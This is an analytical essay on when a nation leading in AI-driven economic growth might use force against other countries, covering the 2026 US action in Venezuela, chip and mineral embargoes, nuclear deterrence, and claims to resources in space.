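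Oil nationalizations were prominent among the official reasons for the US action in Venezuela. In December 2025 President Trump declared a blockade of sanctioned tankers, which he said would last until Venezuela returned the "Oil, Land, and other Assets that they previously stole from us" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says Venezuela stole U.S. oil, land and assets. Here’s the history*, 2026). After Maduro's capture, Vice President Vance said that Trump had offered Maduro ways out if drug trafficking stopped and Venezuela returned the "stolen oil" (Bloomberg's *Maduro Captured, Indicted After US Airstrikes on Venezuela*). In *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela* (2026), Trump also spoke of drugs and of restoring American dominance in the Western Hemisphere.

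The record offers little support for the accusation of theft. FactCheck.org's *Explaining Trump’s Claim That Venezuela ‘Stole’ U.S. Oil* points out that the oil in the ground always belonged to Venezuela. The foreign companies accepted compensation for the 1976 nationalization. When Hugo Chávez took control of further projects in 2007, a State Department spokesman said Venezuela had the right to change its ownership rules, though he hoped it would compensate the companies fairly. ConocoPhillips had a real grievance, since Venezuela had paid only a small part of the company's arbitration awards, but American sanctions were partly responsible for that.

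The United States attacked Venezuela almost 19 years after the 2007 seizures and nearly 13 years after Chávez died, so the seizures can't explain the attack by themselves. They were probably more a justification than a trigger. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said another motive was to limit the involvement of America's adversaries in Venezuela, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela Oil Sector* (2026). This is an uncomfortable precedent for a laggard, because an administration may use a seizure to justify a war even if an earlier one tolerated it.

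Control of Venezuela's oil has changed more than ownership. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and on 29 January she signed a law that lets private companies run oil production and take disputes to independent arbitrators. The state still owns the reservoirs, as Garcia Cano (2026) explains in *Venezuela's acting president signs overhaul easing state control of oil industry*. ExxonMobil's chief executive had called the country "uninvestable" earlier that month, but in November the company signed a memorandum about returning. MercoPress' *Venezuela signs a memorandum with ExxonMobil for the oil major’s return* (2026) stresses that the memorandum is not a contract and that neither side has disclosed any investment figures.

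Some of the losers have been Venezuelan. Martín and Singer (2026) report in *How Venezuela pushed aside a local oil company* that a Californian company won contracts for six oil fields that a Venezuelan businessman's heirs had controlled weeks earlier.

The sums are small for the United States. Trump said in August that it was making "hundreds of billions of dollars" from Venezuela. PolitiFact found that Venezuela's total oil revenue since the capture was about $13 billion, and that it was unclear how much had gone where Trump said. Even if Americans had received all of it, their income over a year would have risen by less than 0.1%. A rich country can evidently use force where it has little to gain economically, if its leaders expect the fighting to be short and easy or have other reasons to act.

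### When force would pay

A leader that considered only money would use force if

pB − C > R

B is what the leader would gain by removing the defence, and p is the chance that force succeeds. C is the expected cost of force, including damage to what the leader wants to capture and other countries' reactions. R is what the leader could get without force, through reprisals, arbitration or a settlement.

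In the earlier oil field example, the foreign company's profits were worth 440 and the government offered 50 in compensation. If force has an even chance of recovering the field, using force is worth 220 before costs. The leader then does better by using force than by accepting the compensation only if force costs less than 170.

The company receives most of the 440 in this calculation, while taxpayers pay for the war and soldiers risk their lives in it. A company can therefore gain from lobbying for an intervention that makes its country poorer. Maurer thinks presidents were drawn in roughly this way. The danger would be greater if one AI company had a large enough share of the leader's economy to strongly influence its government, as might happen.

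Rapid growth at home makes foreign assets less worth fighting for. Suppose the leader's residents earn 5 a year in foreign profits, as in the first worked example, and other countries seize all of it. If the leader can earn 10% on investments at home, those profits are worth 55 today, assuming they stay level. If it can earn 30%, they are worth only about 22, because money spent on a war could instead buy robots that pay for themselves in a little over three years.

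But growth may also make force cheaper. If the leader produces 60 and grows by 30% a year while the others produce 40 and grow by 10%, its economy goes from 1.5 times to eight times the size of theirs in a decade. It could then outspend all of them on weapons with a small part of its income. Robots could also replace soldiers, which would remove one of the main political obstacles to war for a democracy. In the example, the gain from force falls by 60%, so force becomes more attractive if its cost falls by more than that.

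Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised Davidson's argument on LessWrong, expects force to become much easier for the leader to use. If progress were a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary military development. He thinks that even a small country with that lead could defeat a large one. This assumes that factories can turn new designs into weapons almost as fast as AI produces them, and Davidson doubts that industry would speed up so much so soon.

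### The danger in withholding inputs

Scarce foreign inputs can be worth much more to the leader than its foreign profits. Suppose other countries withhold chip-making machines or minerals, and this cuts the leader's growth from 30% to 28% a year. After ten years its output is 708 instead of 827. That year's loss of 119 is more than 20 times the 5 a year it would lose if other countries seized everything its residents owned abroad.

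In RAND's simulations, withholding inputs worked much better than closing markets. This is a serious problem for the laggards, because the defence most likely to slow the leader also gives it the strongest motive to use force.

The oil crisis of 1973–74 supports this reasoning. American officials accepted the loss of the oil companies' fields but took the Arab oil embargo much more seriously. The US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told the British ambassador that it was no longer obvious to him that the United States could not use force. British intelligence then considered how American troops might seize fields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi. In an interview published in January 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger distinguished a dispute over the price of oil from "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world", and would rule out force only in a price dispute.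 According to a study for Congress later that year, a military operation would succeed only if the oil installations suffered little damage and the Soviet Union stayed out.

Chip machines would be harder to capture than oil, because an army that occupied ASML's factories in the Netherlands would still need the company's engineers and foreign suppliers. A leader might have more success threatening something else the Dutch valued. Mines are easier to seize, especially if the leader can send its own robots to work them. A laggard that withholds lithium or copper would therefore face a greater risk of invasion than one that withholds skills, unless the leader could buy the metal elsewhere.

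The countries that supply chips and chip-making machines also depend on the United States for their defence. If the United States were the leader, it could put pressure on Japan or South Korea without attacking anyone, by threatening to withdraw its troops. That would be coercion on the baseline used here, since both countries expect the protection to continue, but the American government would probably call it a decision about its own army.

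### What nuclear weapons can protect

A laggard with nuclear weapons can threaten so much damage that almost no economic gain would justify using force against it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raised this objection to Davidson's essay. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Before 1945, a state's ability to resist depended heavily on its population and industry. It depends much less on them if the state has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Winter-Levy concludes that outgrowing the world would not by itself give a country the power to impose its will on nuclear-armed rivals.

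In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explain that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which is richer than on which cares more about the issue and will accept more risk. Nuclear deterrence therefore works best for protecting territory and a government's survival. A French president could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but hardly against a 100% tariff on wine. France could seize an American data centre with little fear of an American invasion, but it would still have to expect economic reprisals. Its nuclear weapons also would not stop the American share of world output from growing.

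Most laggards don't have this protection. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none of the governments that lost power or fought a war in the cases above had any. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American nuclear weapons, which would deter China if it led in AI but would not deter the United States.

Davidson accepted that leaving out nuclear weapons was an oversight, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. Davidson called this more speculative than the rest of the argument. Another LessWrong reader suggested that deterrence would also weaken if most of the leader's industry and many of its people were in space, out of reach of an attack on Earth.

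Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the response. AI might help with each, for example by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and a rival can use decoys. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding most of a rival's submarines isn't enough. A first strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's in 2025, would leave 30.

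These obstacles are less reassuring if AI improves very quickly. Countermeasures take time to build, and Luisa Rodriguez notes in her summary of the interview that a fast take-off could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapted. The leader would still have to trust a weapon it had never tested in war, and it could lose its own cities if the AI had missed a submarine.

The laggards' response could be dangerous well before the leader reached that point. Lawfare predicts that countries that fear losing their deterrent will take high risks to preserve it. Russia might, for instance, put more missiles on permanent alert or let commanders launch without orders from Moscow. A leader that had never threatened anyone could still face a nuclear crisis because its economy and technology were growing so fast.

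### Force to stay ahead

A leader might also use force even if no laggard had taxed or seized anything. Kokotajlo argues that the leader must at some point turn its economic advantage into control of territory on Earth or resources in space, because followers could catch up once growth reaches the limits of technology. A leader that accepted this argument would have a reason to act while its lead was largest.

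The effect of defences is hard to predict. They may bring an attack by the leader forward if they shorten its lead, but they may prevent one if they keep the laggards strong enough to fight back.

Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on the leader caring a great deal about staying first, and not every leading power has cared that much. By Maddison's estimates, the American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and Britain didn't go to war to prevent it. When the two countries quarrelled in 1895 over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, Britain gave way to American pressure and agreed to arbitration. But Britain would have found a war against the United States very expensive, and an AI leader might not have that reason to hold back.

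The leader could stay ahead without conquering anyone by using resources in space. According to Davidson, a leader with 60% of world output might get only about 60% of those resources if other countries raced it for them, but nearly all of them if the first to arrive could keep others out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they extract there.

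Under the baseline used here, the leader would not be coercing anyone by taking resources in space that nobody else was using, because this would take away no existing trade or service. But driving off another country's spacecraft would be force. A laggard can't use tariffs or seizures against a mine on an asteroid, so it could resist only by getting there itself or by withholding something the leader still needed to build its rockets.
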